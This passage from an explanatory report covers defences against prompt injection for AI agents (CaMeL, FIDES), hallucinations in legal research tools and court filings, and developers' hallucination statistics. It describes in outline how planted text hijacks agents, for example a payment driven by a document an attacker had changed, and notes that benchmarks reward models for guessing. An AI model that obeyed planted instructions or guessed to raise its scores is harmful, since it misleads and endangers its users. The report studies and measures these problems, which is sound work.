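| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The average fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, a relative reduction of about 98%. Almost all of this reduction comes from two older models, and on GPT-5.5 these attacks failed even without CaMeL.

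The attack success rate against GPT-5.5 was 0.0% with and without CaMeL, but the two results support different claims. Without CaMeL, the result shows only that the 949 attacks tested failed. Even if real attacks resembled them, the 95% confidence interval allows a success rate of up to 0.4%. Real attackers would also adapt their wording, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of general robustness.

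With CaMeL, an attacker cannot add a step to the plan by rewording the planted text, however many times they try. If the plan has no step for deleting files and the interpreter works correctly, planted text can't make the agent delete a file. This is a stronger claim than any attack success rate, but it covers only actions outside the plan. It does not measure how often the agent will send a misleading summary or use a wrong address that the rules allow.

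Testing is still necessary, because a proof about the design can miss faults in the software or in how people combine it with other systems. The 0.5% and 0.4% in the table correspond to about nine successful attacks in total. All of them used the route between agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues had identified, which confirmed that the weakness mattered in practice.

Garby and colleagues report that two attacks also succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. The CaMeL paper treats this as outside its scope, since the agent did what the user asked. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic judge counted the planted text in the quotation as a success. This was closer to a grading error than a hijacking, because the judge checks only for matching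 words.

The attack in the payment case also succeeded against the rival system that Garby and colleagues built, in two of 1,296 runs. The system resisted every other attack in their banking tests. When they stopped it from approving the use of untrusted data in its plans, the payment attack failed, but so did legitimate requests to pay a bill from a file.

### How much usefulness is lost

An agent that follows a fixed plan cannot adapt when it learns something unexpected. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. No single sequence of actions will work for every list, so the agent has to read the list before it can choose what to do.

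Three studies measured the loss, each against a different baseline.

| Study | Tasks | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 112 industrial tasks, five models | The same agents without CaMeL | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed on average |
| Garby and colleagues | 16 banking tasks, three runs each, two models | CaMeL with its rules off | 67% and 71% completed with rules off, 37.5% with rules on |
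| Foerster and colleagues | 109 computer tasks | An undefended agent that had solved all 109 | 28% solved with one attempt, 57% with five |

The first two rows measure different parts of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues used no rules, so their 21.6-point loss comes from planning in advance. The two strongest models lost less, 13.4 points, which suggests that better planners can anticipate more of what might happen. Some failures were hard to notice. For example, when a helper agent could not find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the plan continued with the wrong data.

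Both versions in the banking tests planned in advance, so the fall to 37.5% is due to the rules. With only 16 tasks, the estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% extends about 27 points in each direction. However, a different system showed a similar loss on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Garby and colleagues cite results in which it completed 15 of 21 tasks without rules and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with rules. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data, which a strict rule forbids. In a product, the user could approve some of those actions, but this risks the fatigue that Debenedetti and colleagues describe.

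In the same banking tests, among runs that finished, five of 622 attacks succeeded with the rules off and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Separating planning from reading was therefore already stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. The rules stopped the few that remained, but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. That tradeoff may be sensible for an agent that can empty a bank account but not for one that sorts newsletters.

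Garby and colleagues' system completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks with its protections on. They present this as security with almost no loss of usefulness, but the system enforces only some of CaMeL's rules, so its results are not directly comparable with CaMeL's.

Tallam and Miller give an early figure of 67% for the share of all AgentDojo tasks completed with CaMeL. They do not give the rate for an undefended agent, so this figure is not enough to tell how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

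Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so it assumes that someone can pick the right attempt. With one attempt, the agent solved 28% of the tasks. The undefended agent, built on the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also limited to 15 steps per task, which reduced the number it could solve.

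The design also uses more computation. In the tests by Foerster and colleagues, CaMeL processed 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Adding one of the checks against misleading screens raised the figure to 6.57 times.

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, is designed to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. It plans one step at a time and hides data from the planning model only when seeing that data would restrict later actions. With suitable rules, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without rules, every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, let practical attacks through. With rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. But repeated planning uses many tokens. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to computer tasks, it used 29.6 times as many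 as the undefended agent.

### Use in products

*Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 SC Media article for security professionals, reports that CaMeL has no production-grade version and that no mainstream software for running agents has adopted it. Microsoft has published code for FIDES, but that doesn't show that anyone uses it. The studies above all rely on simulated tasks and include no data from deployed systems, so they cannot show how often the rules would interrupt real users, or how many of those users would approve a harmful action without reading the request.

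## Legal research tools that retrieve their sources

CaMeL controls what an agent does, but it does not check whether an answer is true. Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to reduce factual errors in ordinary use. Legal research is a good test of it because anyone with access to a law library can look up the cases an answer cites. Legal research vendors have also made unusually strong promises. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

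### One legal question, step by step

Suppose a lawyer asks when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. The US Supreme Court used this standard in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* to judge whether a state's restrictions were constitutional. The Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, so the correct answer is that courts now apply rational basis review instead. A typical retrieval system handles the question in four steps.

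1. A search program converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for the passages in a legal database.
2. The program selects the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Many systems also match keywords and filter the results.
3. The system gives the selected passages to a language model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and links it to the documents.

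*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Stanford University, compares retrieving sources to taking an open-book exam. The model can copy the date of an obscure case from the record instead of relying on its training. But each step can go wrong, and the study found examples in products that lawyers were paying for.

**The search finds the wrong document.** A similarity search for abortion cases about "undue burden" could return subpoena disputes, which use the same phrase. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther and the text used the word "judge" nine times. Finding the right document can also take legal reasoning. When asked whether a court should grant an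 airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the question was about negligence.

**The model misreads the right document.** Ask Practical Law AI answered the abortion question as if the undue burden standard still applied. All three articles it cited discuss the reversal of Roe v. Wade, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

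Lexis+ AI made a different error on the abortion question by relying on outdated law. It linked to a real case that no court had overturned, but it used that case's description of *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled. Legal databases have to keep old decisions, and an overruled case can match a question as closely as the case that replaced it.

Legal research tools can cite a real case that does not support their claim. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a US Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had held. Another of its answers included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska court had not mentioned the US Supreme Court's case.

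An extra layer can also make an error harder to see. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. Magesh and colleagues saw many answers in which Westlaw's AI tool repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out flagged cases. If so, this step keeps the false statement but drops the citation that would have warned the lawyer.

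### How the Stanford study measured hallucinations

Magesh and colleagues prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024. They had already tried the abortion question, but they registered the others before running them, so they could not pick those based on which ones the tools got wrong.

Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned a particular place or time, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on a solar panel.

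People with legal training judged every answer. They first marked it as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and a single false statement made an answer incorrect. They then checked the citations in correct answers. An answer was grounded if valid sources supported its key claims, misgrounded if it cited sources that did not support them, and ungrounded if it cited none. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. A fourth judge, who had seen only the written criteria, re-marked 48 answers and agreed with the original verdict on 41.

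| Tool | Accurate and grounded | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, hallucinated on 43% of the questions when working without any documents, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate was 26 percentage points lower than GPT-4's, a relative reduction of 60%. Westlaw's was 10 points lower, a relative reduction of 23%.

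The Westlaw comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of retrieval, because Westlaw's tool also appears to have run on GPT-4. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples. The instructions may also have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. The researchers told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, whereas the legal tools received only the question. Discouraging hedging probably leads a model to make more false statements, so the study could overstate the benefit of retrieval.

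Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, largely because so many of its answers were incomplete. It searches only a library of practical guides, not the cases themselves. If we exclude incomplete answers, 21% of answers from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues made a similar calculation that included GPT-4 and found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

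Length also matters, since one false statement is enough to fail an answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words at the same rate of error per word, its hallucination rate would have been roughly

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(350/219) ≈ 0.26

Length alone could therefore explain about 9 points of the 16-point difference between the two tools. This assumes that errors are spread evenly through the text, which is only a rough approximation.

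Magesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of each hallucination by comparing the answer with the documents the tool had listed. Multiplying the share of a tool's hallucinations that involved each cause by the tool's hallucination rate gives the percentage of all questions on which that cause contributed to a hallucination.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research |
|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 8% | 7% |
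| Source that does not apply, such as an overruled case | 6% | 8% |
| Error of reasoning or reading | 5% | 20% |

Some hallucinations had more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than the tools' overall rates. Poor search contributed about equally often in both products. The products differed much more in how the model used the documents, so better search alone would not have prevented most of Westlaw's errors.

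### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI, a more limited Thomson Reuters product, instead of Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim about the Westlaw tool and then tested the other one. The criticism was fair, but Thomson Reuters was partly responsible because it had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the study came out, and the researchers ran the same questions in late May and published the new results within days. The Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

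In a reply reposted by Practice Source, Thomson Reuters then said that the results "differ dramatically" from its own testing and its customers' feedback, and suggested that the types of question in the study were one reason. Magesh and colleagues concede that their questions are not a representative sample of what lawyers ask. They chose hard questions because lawyers most need research tools to help with those, and only the vendors know what customers type.

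The study measured the 33% rate on its own test questions, so it is not the rate at which Westlaw misled its customers in 2024, and the study does not present it as one. But it is high enough to refute a claim of "nearly zero", unless hard questions are extremely rare in practice. Trick questions do not explain the result, because the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions and less accurate on the categories closest to ordinary legal work. Thomson Reuters could settle the matter by publishing its own tests, including the questions and marking criteria.

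After the study's tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and defended a narrower claim. It said that its promise was "not perfection", only that all linked legal citations would be free of hallucinations. By that standard, a citation is free of hallucinations if its link leads to a real case. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could then link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision on school segregation, and still be called hallucination-free.

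### Three different failures

The dispute with LexisNexis is partly about which failures the word covers.

- An invented case does not exist. A lawyer can discover this in a minute by searching for it.
- A real case wrongly described does exist, and the link works. To find the error, the lawyer has to read the decision, check that it is still good law and compare it with the answer.
- An incomplete answer makes no false claim. It wastes the lawyer's time but is unlikely to mislead a court.

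Lexis+ AI may have come close to its promise if only invented cases count as failures, although the study cites a report that the tool cited cases from 2025 before that year began. Its failure rate was 17% if misdescribed cases and other false statements also count. If anything other than a correct answer with valid sources counts as a failure, the rate was 35% for Lexis+ AI, 58% for Westlaw and 80% for Ask Practical Law AI.

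Retrieval is best at preventing invented cases, because it gives the model real ones to work from. It does less to prevent misdescribed cases, which Magesh and colleagues consider potentially more dangerous because they are harder to spot. A working link may even make a lawyer less likely to check the description. A product can therefore invent far fewer cases and still often misdescribe real ones.

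These figures describe products from the spring of 2024. The journal version of the study (2025) reports the same tests, so its results look a year newer than they are. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution for this reason. Newer models probably misread fewer cases, which would have helped Westlaw most, but measuring the improvement would require a new test. GPT-4 without documents is no longer the obvious alternative, since general-purpose chatbots can now search the web.

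### A randomised trial with law students

The Stanford study tested the tools' answers, but a client receives a lawyer's finished work, and the lawyer may catch the tool's errors or add new ones. Randomised trials can measure how using AI affects that finished work. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), randomly assigned law students to work with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

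Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues then ran a trial that included a retrieval tool, described in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan completed six assignments of the kind a junior lawyer receives. The trial had three conditions, assigned at random:

- no AI
- o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before answering
- Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval

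LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports a sample of 127 students, while Clio, the software company that now sells Vincent, reports 137 for the 2026 journal version. Both AI tools substantially improved work quality on four of the six assignments and saved time on nearly all six.

Vincent and o1-preview had different effects on hallucinations. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) summarises the published results as showing that students using Vincent had roughly the same hallucination rate as students using no AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, Vincent's maker at the time, claims that Vincent produced "even fewer" hallucinations than the students did on their own.

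The trial is too small to support vLex's claim if hallucinations were rare. With 127 students, six assignments and three equally common conditions, there would be about 254 pieces of work per condition. If students working alone made such an error in 1% of them, that would be two or three errors, and a tool that halved the rate would produce one or two. Chance could easily reverse a difference that small, so "roughly the same" is the safer reading.

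The trial still has the advantage of random assignment. In ordinary practice, careful lawyers may choose different tools from careless ones, so comparing their filings would mix the effect of the tool with the effect of the lawyer. Random assignment avoids this problem, so the trial gives causal evidence that people can use a retrieval tool to work faster and better without a noticeable rise in hallucinations.

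The comparison between Vincent and o1-preview does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because differences in the underlying model, instructions and interface could also affect how often they hallucinate. To measure retrieval alone, researchers would have to give one group a model with a legal database and another group the same model without the database.

The trial found about as many hallucinations with Vincent as with no AI, while the Stanford study found them in 17% to 33% of answers. These results do not contradict each other. The students could check Vincent's answers before handing in their work, the studies used different products and tasks, and the Stanford questions were deliberately hard.

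### Invented citations in court filings

In practice, people do not always check. The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since kept a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated content, along with a few in which the use of AI was only alleged.

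The list has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. Charlotin listed 1,398 by May 2026. The legal software company Vaquill AI (2026) reported a total of 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The list has grown by an average of about five entries a day since the December count, although some may be older decisions that Charlotin added late.

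Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most entries involve people representing themselves. But lawyers, prosecutors and judges also appear. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI in a murder case that the Supreme Court of Georgia dealt with in May 2026.

 The court sent the case back after throwing out the trial court's order, and imposed a six-month ban on appearing before it.

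Another case shows why asking a model to check its own work is a weak safeguard. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a clerk found made-up quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000.

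Charlotin's database also lists three US decisions from two days in April 2026 in which lawyers had filed invented cases and the tool named was a legal product. The tool was Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel in one decision and LexisNexis in the other two. The entries do not establish how the invented cases arose, or whether the lawyers had also used another program. The LexisNexis entries also do not necessarily mean that the company broke its promise, which covers only linked citations. But a lawyer who pays for a legal database should not assume that every case in a draft is real.

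### Why the counts cannot give a rate

We can't use the database to calculate how often AI puts invented citations into court filings, because it gives neither the number of filings that contain them nor the number of filings prepared with AI.

A count of AI hallucinations based on court decisions misses many of them. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives three reasons: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges do not mention every one that is noticed, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the databases that Charlotin and others can search.

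Nobody knows how many filings are prepared with AI, but the number is probably rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The count can therefore rise while the tools improve, as in this invented example.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 1% | 0.5% |
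| Share of those that reach the database | 20% | 40% |
| Entries in the database | 200 | 800 |

The number of entries quadruples even though the failure rate halves. Better detection alone would have doubled the number of entries, and courts and opposing lawyers now have the software and the motive to look for invented cases.

The same gap prevents a comparison between tools. The Straits Times reports that the filings most often came from mainstream chatbots, especially ChatGPT, and that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable. They may be, but ChatGPT would also appear most often if it had the most users. Its users also include many people without a lawyer, who are less able to check a citation.

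The database is probably also skewed towards the failures that are easiest to find. In July 2026, Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) broke down about 1,800 entries, counting some in more than one category. About 1,500 involved invented cases and about 750 involved misrepresented real cases. In the Stanford study, by contrast, most of the published examples from the retrieval tools misdescribed real cases or laws. The difference could come from the tools, since most people in the database used ordinary chatbots, but a judge can also spot an invented case much faster than a misdescribed one.

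A proper estimate would require a random sample of filings, a check of every citation in them, and reliable information about which tool each person used. Software can do part of the checking by looking up whether each case exists, but deciding whether the case supports the sentence that cites it is much harder to automate.

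## Developers' figures for fewer hallucinations in general-purpose models

People ask general-purpose chatbots about everything from drug doses to football scores, so no single reference source covers all the answers. Developers still publish error figures, usually comparing a new model with their previous one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that with web search on, the model's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. With reasoning, OpenAI said, they were about 80% less likely to contain one than those of o3, its earlier reasoning model.

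### What OpenAI compared

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains where these figures come from. GPT-5 consists mainly of a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering, with a router that chooses between them. OpenAI compared the fast model with GPT-4o and the reasoning model with o3, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Every model could browse the web, so the reductions do not measure the effect of search. A language model with web access graded the answers by picking out the factual claims in each one and looking for minor and major errors.

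OpenAI reported two reductions for each pair of models. The table also gives the underlying rates. The rates for claims come from iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT-5 shows fewer hallucinations but still makes mistakes*, and the rates for answers come from The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here*.

| Comparison | Claims with a minor or major error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5 (fast) | 12.9%, then 9.6% (26% fewer) | 20.6%, then 11.6% (44% fewer) |
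| o3, then GPT-5 (reasoning) | 12.7%, then 4.5% (65% fewer) | 22%, then 4.8% (78% fewer) |

The launch figures of 45% and 80% are the two reductions in the last column, rounded up. They cover only major errors, although the launch announcement says "factual error". The Algorithmic Bridge confuses the two columns when it describes the fall from 22% to 4.8% as a 65% reduction, because those rates are for answers and the 65% is for claims.

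The prompts are a strength because they resemble what customers type. The judge is a weaker point. When OpenAI had people check the same claims, they agreed with the judge on 75% of them. OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the judge tended to catch more errors than the people did. That may be right, but a single agreement figure does not give the judge's error rates for each model.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of wrong claims and also flags 3% of correct ones, whichever model wrote them. The measured fall from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for GPT-5 would then reflect a true fall from about 11.1% to 1.7%, a relative reduction of 85%. If the judge instead flags 3% of o3's correct claims and none of GPT-5's, the true fall is from about 11.1% to 5%, a relative reduction of 55%. The judge's error rates might plausibly differ between the models if, for example, one cites pages that are easier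 to look up.

### Wrong claims and wrong answers

A low error rate per claim can still mean that many answers contain an error. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, it has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of containing at least one error. Real errors tend to come in groups, because a model that has confused two people will get several facts wrong at once, and this reduces the number of answers affected. For example, 200 wrong claims spread at random across 1,000 such answers would affect about 182 of them, but only 20 if the errors came ten to an answer.

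The relative reduction also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. Halving the error rate per claim from 1% to 0.5% cuts the share of 20-claim answers with an error by nearly half, from 18% to 9.5%. Halving it from 10% to 5% cuts that share only from 88% to 64%. A developer can also lower the rate per claim without correcting anything, by adding obvious truths to answers. Adding ten such claims to an answer with one false claim in ten lowers its error rate from 10% to 5%.

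GPT-5's figures show the opposite pattern, with a larger reduction for answers than for claims, probably because the two columns count different errors. If the reasoning model made ten claims per answer and 4.5% of them were wrong independently, about 37% of its answers would contain an error. OpenAI's figure of 4.8% is much lower because it leaves out answers with only minor errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same answers. The chance of finding any mistake in an answer is therefore higher than 4.8%.

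Some newer tests score each answer as a whole, and very strictly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, on which a piece of work with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, passed at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But a submission must also meet every other requirement in its brief, so a higher pass rate could come from more complete work rather than fewer errors.

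### Figures for later models

OpenAI published new figures in December 2025 in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. Aigazine reports the following figures for the reasoning versions.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2's improvement looks larger against GPT-5.1 than against GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5.1 and 27% fewer than GPT-5. It gave 34% fewer answers with a major error than GPT-5.1 and 21% fewer than GPT-5.

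GPT-5's own rates had also changed since August. Its share of wrong claims had fallen from 4.5% to 1.1%, but its share of answers with a major error had risen from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model alone is unlikely to move the two rates so far in opposite directions. OpenAI had more probably changed the prompts, the judge or the way it counted claims. The difference between August's 22% and December's 5.8% is therefore not a reliable measure of progress.

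By autumn 2026 OpenAI was presenting a different kind of test. The hallucination section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is headed "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". The same heading appears in its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026), the latter covering GPT-6.1 Terra.

Cases that users have flagged are useful because they come from real failures, but they can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each get 50 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, with 20 of those questions in common. Users flag the old model's 50 errors, and the developer runs both models on the flagged questions. The old model fails on all 50 and the new one on 20. The developer could report 60% fewer errors, although both models are wrong on 5% of the original questions. This problem goes away if the flagged answers came from a third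 model, or if the developer also tests on cases that nobody flagged.

The only figure for GPT-6.1 Terra comes from a trade news site. In *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, Blake (2026) reports that the model's factual error rate on OpenAI's internal tests, at low reasoning effort, fell from 53.6% to 16.7%, a relative reduction of 69%. If the figure comes from flagged cases, a high starting rate is to be expected, and the effect in the example above could explain part of the fall. Terra's 16.7% can't be compared with GPT-5's 4.8% because the two tests use different questions.

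Updates can also make a model less accurate. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for free ChatGPT accounts, so it would flatter less and write shorter answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though lower rates than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed the six rates only in a chart. On OpenAI's health questions, answers became 12% shorter and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Shorter answers contain fewer claims, so the share of answers with an error should have fallen if accuracy per claim had stayed the same.

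An earlier update shows a smaller change of the same kind. In October 2025 OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 49% and 52% for two successive versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A figure published at launch therefore applies to one version of a product, and customers may be using another within weeks.

### Declining to answer

A model can make fewer errors by learning more facts or by declining to answer more often when it is unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues explain why models guess. Three of the four work at OpenAI and the other at Georgia Tech.

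Kalai and colleagues trace some hallucinations to the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can only memorise facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that has had only this first stage of training will make errors on such facts even if the text contains no errors. The error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

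Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but most tests reward guessing, so developers who train models to do well on them also train them to guess. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained a hallucination.

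In an invented example of the opposite approach, a developer's model A answers all of 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Its successor, model B, gets 58 right and 12 wrong, and declines the other 30.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 58 | 3% fewer |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 12 | 70% fewer |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 40% | 17% | 57% lower |
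| Right answers minus wrong answers | 20 | 46 | 26 points higher |

A developer could truthfully announce that B produces 70% fewer hallucinations than A, although it also gives two fewer right answers. B is still the better model for most purposes because it gives 28 fewer wrong answers. However, A ranks higher on a test that counts only right answers.

Two of OpenAI's small models showed almost exactly this pattern on SimpleQA without web access. According to the OpenAI card, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, so it declined about 1%. The small reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it declined about 52%. Wrong answers fell by 65%, while right answers fell by 8%. Among the questions each model answered, the share it got wrong fell only from 76% to 54%.

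Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it needs to be. The instruction sets a threshold t, such as 90%, and the test deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and declining otherwise. At t = 50%, the penalty is one point, and model B beats A by 46 to 20. At t = 90%, the penalty is nine points, so A would score −300 and B −50, and a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of zero. The right threshold depends on the use. A pharmacist can tolerate far fewer errors than someone choosing a name for a pub quiz team, and so needs a higher threshold.

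### Search, reasoning and the model itself

Every model in OpenAI's headline comparison had search on, but everything else about the models changed at once. The other tests in the card help to separate the causes.

OpenAI asked GPT-5 and o3 for long answers about people, objects and concepts. GPT-5 with reasoning made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether browsing was on or off. In the short biographies, 1.0% of GPT-5's claims and 5.7% of o3's were wrong, according to Weights & Biases. OpenAI used o3 itself to grade the answers, and it may have overlooked errors that it tends to make.

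GPT-5 improved much less on the short questions in SimpleQA. Without web access, GPT-5 with reasoning got 55% right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. That is 13% fewer wrong answers, and nearly all of the difference comes from declining about 5% of the questions. The two results are compatible because a model writing a biography can leave out a doubtful date, but a model asked for that date must either answer or decline. GPT-5 seems to have become much better at selecting what to include, without storing many more obscure facts.

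The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate. On ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5 made a major error in 4.8% of answers with reasoning and 11.6% without, but these are separately trained models, so reasoning is not their only difference. In the previous generation, o3 reasoned before answering and had an error rate of 22%, close to the 20.6% of GPT-4o, which did not reason first, so reasoning by itself evidently did not guarantee fewer errors. OpenAI writes that it especially focused on reducing hallucinations when the model reasons about complex factual questions, and this training may explain more of the improvement than the extra thinking time.

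Other published figures combine the effects of more than one change. Blake cites a study by First Page Sage, a marketing firm, in which web search and extended reasoning together brought the hallucination rate down to 8.6%. That figure doesn't show how much each contributed. The study also tested a single change, an instruction to flag uncertainty, which reduced hallucinations by 26.9%.

Search also has limits that reasoning doesn't remove. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but point out that if the scoring rewards guesses, a model still does better by guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive. Search doesn't help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

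### Why independent benchmarks disagree

Outside organisations also publish hallucination rates, and their results for similar models range from about 1% to over 90%. They are measuring different things.

| Benchmark | Task | What counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Answer hard factual questions from memory | Answering wrongly instead of declining |
| SimpleQA Verified | Answer short factual questions from memory | Wrong answers and, less heavily, declining |
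| FACTS | Four tests: memory, web search, images and supplied documents | Inaccurate answers, averaged over the tests |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summarise a supplied document | Statements that the document does not support |
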